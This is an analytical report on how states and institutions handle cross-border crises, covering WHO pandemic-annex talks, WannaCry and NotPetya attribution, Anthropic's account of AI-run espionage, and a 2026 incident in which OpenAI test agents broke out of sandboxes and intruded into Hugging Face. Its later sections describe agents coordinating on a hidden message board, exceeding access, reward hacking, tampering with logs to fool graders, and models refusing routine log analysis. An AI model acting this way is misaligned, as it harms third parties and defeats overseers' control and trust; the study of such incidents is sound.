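Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* describes the main dispute, in which developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. If a laboratory in a poor country uploaded the genome of a new virus, and a foreign company downloaded it anonymously, signed no contract and used it to design a vaccine, the country would struggle to prove that the company owed it any doses. Developed countries also have a practical reason for their position, since researchers work faster when they do not need permission to use each sequence.

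At the September 2026 meeting, delegates were still discussing which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and databases to include, and whom an advisory group should report to (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Some saw no reason to rush. In November, the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou returned to lead the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That month's round also ended without a finished text. Governments again aimed to submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

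On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO and ended American participation in the treaty talks. The withdrawal took effect a year later.

Governments did finish a smaller project in June 2024, when they amended the International Health Regulations, the existing binding rules on reporting outbreaks, to create a higher alert level called a pandemic emergency. The amendments took effect in September 2025, although the United States rejected them.

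### What caused the delay?

The dispute about the virus's origin explains little of the delay over the annex. Even if Chinese records proved that the virus came from a farm or a laboratory, poor countries would still want guaranteed doses and companies would still want easy access to sequences. The same conflict arose in 2007, when Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu because companies abroad could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments took until 2011 to agree on a framework for sharing pandemic flu viruses and the benefits of using them, even though nobody needed to settle where H5N1 came from.

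COVID-19 made the conflict worse, since rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses. Sovereignty was another obstacle, because critics in several countries feared the treaty would let the WHO impose lockdowns. Negotiators expressly ruled this out in response. None of these problems depended on how the virus originated.

The origin dispute did more damage to American participation. Trump's withdrawal order cited the WHO's handling of a pandemic "that arose out of Wuhan" and its failure to show independence from its members' political influence. Trump also complained in the order that the United States paid far more than China, so the origin was only part of the reason. The talks had missed their first deadline before the order, while the United States was still taking part.

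The dispute probably also limited what governments could put in the agreement. A country that had refused audits of its own laboratories was unlikely to accept compulsory ones, and many other governments also dislike foreign inspectors. The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID's origins are hampering our ability* (2025) argues that the dispute is making the next pandemic harder to prevent. This is most convincing for scientific cooperation, because officials who expect blame have a reason to withhold samples and data, and less convincing as an explanation of the agreement's timetable.

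A known source might not have brought quick agreement. If investigators had proved early in 2020 that the virus leaked from a laboratory, other governments would probably have demanded compensation, and China would have had a strong reason to stay out of any treaty that supported those claims. Proof of spillover from a farm would have been easier to negotiate over, since many countries trade wild animals and could imagine the next outbreak starting at home. The Chatham House team is right that the pandemic's contested origin made cooperation harder, but arguments over vaccines and sovereignty have slowed progress since 2020 at least as much.

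### Answers to the five questions

1. **How soon outsiders knew the source, and when those concerned admitted it.** The WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Scientists have still not established how the virus first infected people, and the Chinese government says it came from abroad.
2. **Where the harm landed.** It reached every country, with at least 20 million deaths by the WHO's estimate.
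3. **Whom governments and the public blamed.** The American government blames a Wuhan laboratory and, since 2026, Fauci as well. China denies a leak and points to imported goods and the United States. Several other governments criticised China for withholding data without endorsing either explanation.
4. **What already existed.** The WHO had almost every state as a member, and the International Health Regulations already required governments to report dangerous outbreaks.
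5. **What governments built, and how fast.** They amended the regulations after about four and a half years and adopted a treaty after nearly five and a half. In November 2026 the treaty still lacked its annex and was not in force, and the United States had left the WHO.

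## Cyberattacks that one state blames on another, from WannaCry to AI-run espionage

With COVID-19, the government under suspicion controlled most of the evidence. After a cyberattack, the accusers often withhold evidence too, because publishing it could expose their spies. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks damaged computers on several continents within days, but the United States took more than seven months to formally blame North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Both countries denied responsibility. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model for espionage, and most of the evidence was in the company's records.

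### How investigators attribute a cyberattack

Tracing an attack to computers in one country does not prove that its government was responsible, because attackers often work through machines that belong to other people. Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017), in *Stateless Attribution*, a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describe three kinds of evidence that investigators combine:

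- **Technical traces.** Attackers leave code, timestamps and the addresses of the machines they used. The thieves who tried to take $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 left code that spelled "foundation" as "fandation". Researchers also found that they had reused code from the Lazarus group, which investigators associate with North Korea.
- **Political circumstances.** Investigators ask who stood to gain and who had the skill. Many people suspected Russia of attacking Ukraine's power grid in 2015 because of the target and the specialised knowledge required.
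- **Intelligence.** Intercepted messages and informants can show who gave an order, which code alone rarely does. Few governments can collect such material, and they seldom publish it.

Each kind of evidence can mislead. In April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and filled its social media accounts with Islamic State propaganda. The messages and the apparent motive both pointed to jihadists, but by June a security company had traced the attack to a group linked to the Russian government.

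Analysts then state how likely their conclusion is, separately from their confidence in the evidence. When the UK government blamed a later series of attacks on Russian military intelligence, it reported that its National Cyber Security Centre had "high confidence" that the Russians were "almost certainly" responsible. "Almost certainly" meant a probability of at least 95 percent.

Blaming a government also involves judging whether the attackers acted on its orders. If analysts put the chance that a certain military unit carried out an attack at 95 percent, and the chance that, if so, it was acting on its leaders' orders at 90 percent, the chance that both are true is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 percent. Ministers must decide whether that is enough to accuse another country in public. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, argues that naming the ultimately responsible party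 is largely a legal, policy and political matter.

Britain's technical agency judged that the Russian military was almost certainly responsible for NotPetya, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. The government then cited that assessment and "the broader context" when it held the Kremlin responsible. Governments often prefer not to blame another state. Davis and colleagues note that once officials name a culprit, they face pressure to respond effectively, which even powerful countries find difficult.

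### Where WannaCry and NotPetya did their damage

WannaCry started on 12 May 2017 and infected about 300,000 computers in 150 countries. It was ransomware, software that locks people's files and demands payment, but paying did not unlock them. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It also looked like ransomware, but the British government concluded that its main purpose was to disrupt Ukraine. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, a legal case file from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, explains that the attack first spread through tax-accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used.

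The Slovak security firm ESET counted WannaCry and NotPetya infections by country. The CyberWire published the WannaCry figures, and the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN published the NotPetya figures.

| Country | Share of ESET's WannaCry detections | Share of ESET's NotPetya detections |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 45.1% | 0.8% |
| Ukraine | 11.9% | 75.2% |
| Taiwan | 11.6% | Not among the countries listed |
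| Germany | Not among the top six | 9.1% |
| Poland | Not among the top six | 5.8% |

The NotPetya figures cover only ESET's customers (Fortune, 2017), although UNIAN presented them as shares of all infections worldwide. This matters because ESET's six worst-hit countries for WannaCry do not include China, which the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Global Weekly Executive Summary, May 24, 2017* (2017) ranked second to Russia, with four times as many infected machines as the United States.

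The number of infected machines is also a poor measure of harm. WannaCry's worst known disruption was in Britain's health service, which had far fewer infections than Russia. NotPetya's cost also extended well beyond the machines it infected. Microsoft found more than 12,500 infected machines in Ukraine and others in 64 more countries, and Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage in billions of dollars.

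### Seven months to a formal accusation

Private suspicions about WannaCry came months before official accusations. According to The Hill, the press reported in June 2017 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had blamed North Korea for the attack. British officials publicly blamed North Korea in October, and the White House did so in December.

Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, defended the delay at a briefing (White House, 2017). He said that analysts had compared the attack with North Korea's earlier tools, infrastructure and habits, and that a wrong accusation would have harmed the United States more than a quick one would have helped it. He could not share some of the evidence because it was classified.

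Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan endorsed the accusation after seeing the American analysis. Russia and China, which had suffered badly, were not on Bossert's list. Judged by harm alone, they had at least as much reason to join as New Zealand did. The governments that accepted the secret American evidence already trusted the United States. Four of them belong with it to the Five Eyes, a long-standing intelligence-sharing arrangement, and Japan is an American military ally.

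On 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the NotPetya attack, Britain blamed Russia for it. The United States followed within hours, and Australia also blamed Russia.

Neither accused government admitted responsibility. North Korea called the charge a "grave political provocation", according to DW's *North Korea denies US cyberattack accusation* (2017). One of its diplomats at the United Nations told the Americans to "show us the evidence", The Washington Times (2017) reported. The Russian embassy in London dismissed the British statement as unsupported by evidence, according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). The accusers could not fully answer this objection without exposing their sources, so the accused could raise it at little risk.

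Some also blamed the NSA for WannaCry. The attackers had exploited a software weakness using leaked tools that the NSA was believed to have developed, and both Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Vladimir Putin criticised the agency for hoarding such weaknesses. Their explanation implied that intelligence agencies should report weaknesses to software makers, while the American government's implied that North Korea should be punished. Bossert denied that the NSA bore any blame and said that the government disclosed almost 90 percent of the weaknesses it found. Despite its criticism of the NSA, Microsoft agreed that North Korea was behind the attack.

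### Sanctions and voluntary norms

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that countries should not damage one another's critical infrastructure. But a successor group broke up without agreement in June 2017, after WannaCry and just before NotPetya. The two worldwide attacks came within seven weeks of each other but did not lead to a treaty or a new agency.

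The European Union created a legal basis for sanctions against cyberattackers in May 2019. It first used these powers in July 2020, against people and organisations that it linked to several attacks, including WannaCry and NotPetya. In 2021 all UN members endorsed the 2015 norms, which made them politically but not legally binding. *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, calls this a substantial advance but finds that agreement on norms has not been enough by itself. Countries later set up a directory of officials to contact about serious incidents, a modest standing procedure that does not require anyone to settle who was responsible.

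The response was weak partly because the attack was deliberate. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union could support a duty to warn its neighbours because it had not meant to harm them and did not want another accident. A government that attacks deliberately will not send a warning. Many governments that condemn cyberattacks also conduct them, so strict rules and intrusive inspections would bind the accusers as well. The dispute over who was responsible therefore explains only part of the failure. Even if North Korea had confessed, the United States would still have wanted to punish it, and other governments would have wanted to keep their own hacking tools.

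### What Anthropic reported about GTG-1002

Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, a tool that lets an AI agent write and run software. In mid-September 2025 its staff noticed suspicious activity. Over the next ten days they banned accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. They published their findings on 13 November.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the group the code name GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

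The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, perhaps four to six times in each operation. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work, which is at most about 14 percent of their combined time.

The human role looks much larger when measured in decisions instead of hours, because people decided whom to attack, whether to proceed and what to steal. Anthropic's description of a large attack "without substantial human intervention" is therefore fair about the labour but a poor guide to responsibility. The AI agent was doing what its operators wanted, so this was not a control incident. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, which meant the operators had to check its results.

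Anthropic gave much less evidence for the Chinese link than detail about the campaign. In its shorter summary, the company said it had "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored. The full report states the link as fact and describes the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, but does not explain how Anthropic ruled out a criminal group, another government or a false trail.

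Security researchers soon complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that other defenders could look for in their own records. Some doubted that the AI had worked as independently as the company claimed, and others suspected that the report was a sales pitch or an argument for stricter regulation. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary to say that the AI had made thousands of requests, often several per second, rather than thousands of requests per second.

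Fuller evidence can give critics something specific to test, even if the accused state admits nothing. In 2013 the American security firm Mandiant accused a unit of the Chinese army of stealing data from at least 141 organisations. It published more than 3,000 technical indicators, the locations of buildings it thought the hackers used, and details of three people. China's foreign ministry called this "groundless criticism", and its defence ministry replied that anyone can steal an internet address. Jeffrey Carr, an executive at a rival security firm, argued that Mandiant had not ruled out other attackers.

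Anthropic may have had good reasons for its silence, such as protecting victims or concealing how it detects misuse. Mandiant itself acknowledged that attackers abandon their tools once the indicators are public. Admitting that criminals or spies misused a product is also not obviously good advertising, although Anthropic presented Claude as a tool for defenders. These considerations make it plausible that the attack happened, but they give much less support to the claim of Chinese state involvement, which outsiders still have to take on trust.

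China did not accept Anthropic's accusation, and its officials repeated their usual position that the country opposes hacking. No group of governments is known to have publicly backed the accusation, whereas five American allies backed the one over WannaCry.

### The five questions for three attacks

| Question | WannaCry, 2017 | NotPetya, 2017 | GTG-1002, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon outsiders knew the source, and when those concerned admitted it | The United States formally blamed North Korea after seven months; North Korea denies it | Britain and the United States formally blamed Russia after nearly eight months; Russia denies it | Anthropic blamed a Chinese state group two months after detecting the activity; China does not accept this |
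| Where the harm landed | About 150 countries, with many infections in Russia and China and severe disruption in British hospitals | Mostly Ukraine, with large losses for multinational companies | A handful of confirmed victims among about 30 targets in several countries |
| Whom governments and the public blamed | North Korea, and in some accounts the NSA | The Russian military and the Kremlin | A Chinese state-sponsored group, on one company's word |
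| What already existed | UN norms from 2015 and allied intelligence-sharing | The same | The same norms, endorsed by all UN members, and EU sanctions powers |
| What governments built, and how fast | No treaty or agency; EU sanctions powers after two years | The same | No known international institution |

### The company as witness

WannaCry involved both the people who wrote the attack and the agency whose leaked tools they used. An attack that uses AI involves more parties. The developer of the model, the operator who instructs the model and the state that sponsors the operator may all be in different countries. In Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, an American company made the model and the Chinese state sponsored the group. A government in China's position could reply that an American product broke into the victims' computers and that its maker should have prevented it. Each government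 would then have an explanation of the attack that made the other country responsible for the remedy.

AI may also remove some of the traces that investigators use, such as misspellings, working hours and reused code, which reveal human habits. GTG-1002 relied mostly on publicly available security tools, which many other groups also use, and an AI agent can work at any hour. Some evidence remains, since people still have to approve decisions and pay for accounts.

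The company that runs the model may hold a better record of an attack than investigators have had before. Its logs can contain the operator's instructions and the agent's actions in order, and account details. They could show what the attackers wanted, which investigators of earlier attacks had to infer from code or learn from spies. But other governments cannot check the logs for themselves the way Sweden's neighbours could check the fallout from Chernobyl. Victims can check what happened on their own systems, but usually not who gave the instructions.

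Such a company has interests that may bias its account. Its own product did the harm, it competes with other developers, and it may depend on its home government for contracts or licences. An admission against its own interest, such as OpenAI's finding in July 2026 that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, is easier to believe. An accusation against a rival of its home country needs more evidence.

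Companies now make many such accusations or disclosures. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 code names under a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Most foreign ministries could not investigate that many cases individually, even with access to the company's records.

If GTG-1002 had run an open-weight model on hardware it owned or rented, Anthropic would have had nothing to discover. Investigators would have had to rely on the victims' computers, intelligence, and perhaps the records of a hardware rental company. Attackers who know a provider is watching have a reason to switch to open-weight models, so the provider's records, the best new source of evidence, may be available mainly for careless attackers and accidents.

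Researchers have proposed two ways to improve the record. One is to attach an identifier to an AI agent's requests, so that a website or a bank can tell which system is contacting it and who is responsible for it. Services could refuse agents that lack one. This would help after an accident, when the operator has little reason to hide, but spies could remove the identifier or steal someone else's.

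Other proposals would have developers and operators keep records of the agent's instructions, its actions and the tools it used, and give them to investigators on request after an incident. Investigators could then tell whether someone ordered an intrusion, the agent misunderstood a harmless task, or a third party tricked it with text planted on a web page. The difference matters to diplomats because the same damage could come from a foreign government's hostile act or from an accident that embarrassed that government.

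### Proposals for a neutral investigator

North Korea and Russia both objected that their accusers had not shown the evidence. Before those accusations, several groups had proposed an independent body whose findings would be harder to dismiss. Microsoft and the Atlantic Council, a Washington policy institute, each suggested one modelled on the IAEA, and the Atlantic Council's version would also have settled disputes between states. The University of Washington (2017) studied investigations of earlier attacks and proposed a body with balanced geographic representation, transparency and internal accountability.

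Davis and colleagues, whose study Microsoft funded, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. It would have 20 to 40 expert representatives from technology companies, universities and research organisations around the world. It would work as follows:

1. The victim of an attack asks the consortium to investigate and gives it access to the affected computers.
2. The members choose which requests to accept, much as the US Supreme Court hears about 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 cases put to it each year.
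3. A small team, often fewer than ten people, collects the evidence, and members analyse it independently.
4. The members seek a consensus. If they fail, they record majority and minority opinions.
5. The consortium publishes its evidence and its confidence in the result, and leaves any punishment to others.

Davis and colleagues argued that governments should not be members of the consortium because states often rely on evidence they will not publish, accuse one another for political reasons, and would steer the consortium away from their own operations. They accepted that it could not solve some cases without government intelligence. They also admitted that companies can have ties to governments, and hoped that a diverse membership and outside review would limit the influence of those ties.

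Davis and colleagues judged that two earlier international investigations had convinced most third parties by publishing technical evidence. A multinational team concluded that North Korea had sunk a South Korean warship, the *Cheonan*, in 2010, and a Dutch-led team traced the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 to Russian units. North Korea and Russia denied the findings.

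Nine years later, no neutral body is known to have the authority to say which state carried out a cyberattack. Microsoft helped fund the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva organisation founded in 2019 that documents attacks and helps victims, but governments have not given it that authority. The likely reasons were already visible in 2017. Major powers did not want an outsider examining their operations, and the United States had said it would not support an arms-control treaty for cyber weapons. A private consortium could have avoided treaty negotiations, but it would have needed money, competing companies willing to share their methods, and victims willing to open their networks. The RAND study contained little about funding.

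The case for excluding governments is weaker when AI is involved. Davis and colleagues assumed that the victim would hold most of the evidence and would want to cooperate. With a hosted AI model, the provider holds some of the key evidence, and it may face lawsuits or fines over what its product did. A private consortium could request the logs, but only a government or a court could compel the company to hand them over. The objection to letting governments control the verdict still applies, since several may be running their own AI-assisted operations.

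A narrower task might be more acceptable. Outside experts could examine a provider's logs and report which system carried out the intrusion, what instructions it had received and whether the company's account was accurate, without naming a state. Governments could then use a private line, such as the incident channel the United States and China announced in September 2026, to argue about who was behind the operator. This would separate the source and mechanism from responsibility, as the negotiators did in 1986. But the foreign government would have to trust experts working in the company's home country, and the experts would have no logs to examine if the attackers had used an open-weight model.

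## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: a clear cause inside one company

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, announced that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The announcement came eight days after the attack ended, whereas governments accused of cyberattacks rarely confess. Nobody had told the agents to do it, so the break-in was a control incident, meaning a significant action by an AI agent that goes beyond its task or oversight limits and that no operator or attacker instructed. Both companies agree on where the attack came from, but it is still unclear why the agents did it and who should be held responsible.

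### Two companies investigate one attack

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products to see what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. A model that OpenAI kept for internal research did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, played a smaller part.

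OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 26 May | During training, agents left notes for one another in an internal software store, and some reached the internet | A team inside OpenAI saw some of it |
| 26 June to 5 July | Agents under test took control of the store and overloaded it | OpenAI's security staff, who repaired the store; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
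| 8 to 10 July | Agents rebuilt their message board, got online again and found Hugging Face login details that users had exposed | OpenAI had not yet detected it |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker | The public |
| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI followed up a separate alert and linked its agents to the attack | Both companies |
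| 21 July | OpenAI admitted that its models were behind it | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its report, and investigators from METR and Redwood Research published theirs | The public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not name a culprit. The company thought a deliberate attacker was using an autonomous agent system, but it did not know whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or was running an open-weight one. It reported the matter to law enforcement. The software that directed the agents looked like a tool for security research, which was a correct clue to the source, but criminals can use such tools too.

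Hugging Face's staff at first had trouble analyzing the evidence. Commercial AI models refused to process the attack logs because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines to help them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

OpenAI found the connection partly by luck. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. The alert two days later concerned an unrelated problem, agents misusing accounts inside OpenAI's research network. While following it up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details in an outside account where the agents had stored files, and on 20 July they warned Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face had already changed two of them because its investigators knew the attacker had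 taken them. Hugging Face's records also showed the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

These matches make the attribution much stronger than Anthropic's accusation against a Chinese group, which rests on one company's word. OpenAI and Hugging Face each collected their evidence before they knew about the other's. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covered the announcement on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, but that it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

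### Why the United Nations dates the events from May

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, published a brief on the case, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The page for the brief places the events "between May and July 2026". That period covers everything the agents did in OpenAI's training runs and tests, including their earlier escapes onto the internet and the damage to OpenAI's own systems. The break-in at Hugging Face itself took three days.

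A UN News report, reproduced in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), summarized this as a hack of Hugging Face between May and July. That is misleading, but the confusion has some basis, because on 13 and 26 May agents in training did use Hugging Face login details they had found online. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July attack. The outside investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July because OpenAI had defined that week as the incident.

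If the account starts on 11 July, the attack looks like a surprise over one weekend. Starting in May makes OpenAI look more responsible, because it includes the weeks in which the company could have prevented the attack. On 27 June, after a security alert, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. When the store crashed a week later, responders found that agents had taken control of it, but the leaders in charge of incidents did not grasp what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

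### The scale of the attack and the harm it did

METR is an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research studies AI safety. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor examined how the agents had organised the attack. About 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, one agent set up the main board and more than 50 others found it within hours. They shared tools and login details and assigned one another work. One coordinating agent issued about a tenth of the assignments posted while it was active.

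The numbers describe a large operation, but the established damage is much smaller:

| Whose systems | What the agents reached | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its software store and part of its research network | An outage and the cost of rebuilding; no effect on customers' data, according to OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | 41 data-processing servers, four private code repositories and administrator-level control of a group of machines | Stolen login details and some internal data |
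| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | One application | The agents used it as a relay; Modal says its own platform was unharmed |
| A service that OpenAI does not name | One user's account | The agents stored files there; OpenAI found no other harm |

Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or published software. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, a blog post by the security company Recorded Future, reports that Hugging Face also found the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the kind of test they were taking. Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited.

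OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal are all American companies. The nationalities of the Modal customer, the unnamed service and the people whose login details the agents used are not public, so some of the victims may have been abroad. Hugging Face advised its users, who are spread across the world, to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which is a very mild cross-border harm. After Chernobyl, Swedish officials could measure caesium in their fields, but no foreign government is known to have found comparable damage from this attack.

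On 13 July the agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed adding the change to the main code, but it never reached the live product. If a harmful change had entered software that developers download, it could have spread to many countries at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did.

Rumours have exaggerated the harm as well. The American entrepreneur Andrew Yang said sources at an AI company told him the agents had left self-replicating code on public forums. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* notes that nobody has confirmed this.

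### Poor containment, a bad test or goals learned in training

Naming OpenAI settled the source. The mechanism is harder, because at least three explanations fit the evidence and each implies a different remedy.

The simplest explanation is poor containment. Many agents shared the same login for the software store, through which they could reach the internet. Recorded Future points out that the agents mostly used techniques familiar from human-led attacks. Even after OpenAI had repaired the store, agents running on another internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and regained control of it on 19 July. But some of the flaws the agents exploited were previously unknown and were in another company's software. An expert interviewed by Scientific American thought that better planning could have limited the breach, but he also said that models had become capable enough for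 a failed test to do real damage elsewhere. Although better containment would have kept the agents in, its absence does not explain why so many of them tried to get out.

The test itself gave them a reason. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model has solved 198 of them in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress, who says the researchers essentially triggered the incident by setting about 200 impossible tasks. He may be overstating it, since tasks that no model has solved may still be possible. Agents also joined the board more often when they had longer to work, so hard tasks may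 have led them to it partly by keeping them working longer. The message board in May had a similar origin, because agents in training needed files they had no permitted way to reach.

OpenAI's evidence about training helps explain why these agents did not give up when they faced an impossible task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward if a grader accepts the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. If the grader cannot distinguish solving a problem from copying the answer, training strengthens copying too. This is called reward hacking. OpenAI found that one agent, assigned to recreate a hidden software library, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Over one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed off-limits systems more and more often, and their serious unauthorised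 exchanges with other agents rose sharply. OpenAI had trained the model to persist and to collaborate, and in July it did both in ways that nobody had approved.

When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers receive, the models' tendency to attack systems they should have left alone fell by more than a hundredfold in some experiments. This complicates the training explanation, because it shows that the circumstances of the test mattered a great deal. However, these were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and a low rate is less reassuring when there are many agents. A hundredfold drop would still leave about seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, though seven might never have found one another.

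Investigators also disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) reports a similar view from Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis and thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The outside investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), who co-wrote the METR study, says in a post that within four hours agents had found a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and some tried to tamper with their logs. This makes METR's explanation plausible, since agents that already had a way to produce answers had less need to steal them. Taking the solutions off the internet also looks less promising as a remedy, because it would not have removed the agents' reason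 to deceive the scorer.

The outside investigation was brief. According to METR's opening statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026), the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they expressly noted. They could not read all the records themselves and, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught them. This reliance matters little for identifying the source of the attack, which the two companies' matching records had already established, but much more for claims about the agents' motives. According to The Decoder, METR had called in late July, about a month before it published these findings, for deeper investigations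 of serious incidents, ideally by independent researchers, into the motives behind misbehaviour and how training produced them.

### The UN panel and its critics

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two interpretations of the intrusion. The default interpretation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who co-chairs the panel, says that three long-predicted conditions came together: a goal that conflicts with people's intentions, the ability to pursue it and an environment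 that allows it.

Passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* explain why the panel worries more about wrong goals than about ordinary errors. Greater competence usually reduces errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but it makes a system that pursues the wrong goal more dangerous. In this case, a system better at hacking would have found more ways out of the sandbox.

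The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and it does not estimate how likely a severe case is. OpenAI did stop its agents, but at least a week after they had entered another company's systems. The panel does not take this as assurance that people will be able to control more capable agents.

The panel also tells governments that AI failures can cross borders and that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It makes no recommendations but reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. It suggests that AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security. Hindustan Times reported that it must now be treated as one, which is a much stronger claim.

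Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to this framing in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They think the system did exactly what its builders set it up to do, since OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules. In their view, the panel makes a company's misconduct look like a technical mystery when ordinary liability would be reason enough to act. They also criticise language that suggests agents have minds, such as the panel's statement that some agents "willingly" risked losing their reward for the good of the group. They argue that an agent's written reasoning reflects only what text is plausible given its training and the input.

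They are right to be cautious about motives, but investigators can observe what agents do as well as what they write. OpenAI found that some agents had tried to erase or alter records of their own work to deceive the automatic graders, and they did so whatever the accompanying text meant. It found little evidence that they had tried to deceive people. The panel said that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour followed from companies' choices about training and access. Its critics fairly complain that the brief does not always keep to this.

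The critics and the panel disagree less about the mechanism than their tone suggests. If training rewarded cheating, the agents did what they had been taught to do, as the critics say, but not what OpenAI wanted, which is what the panel means by misalignment. OpenAI also describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their tasks. This does not reduce the company's responsibility, because it chose the training, the test and the safeguards.

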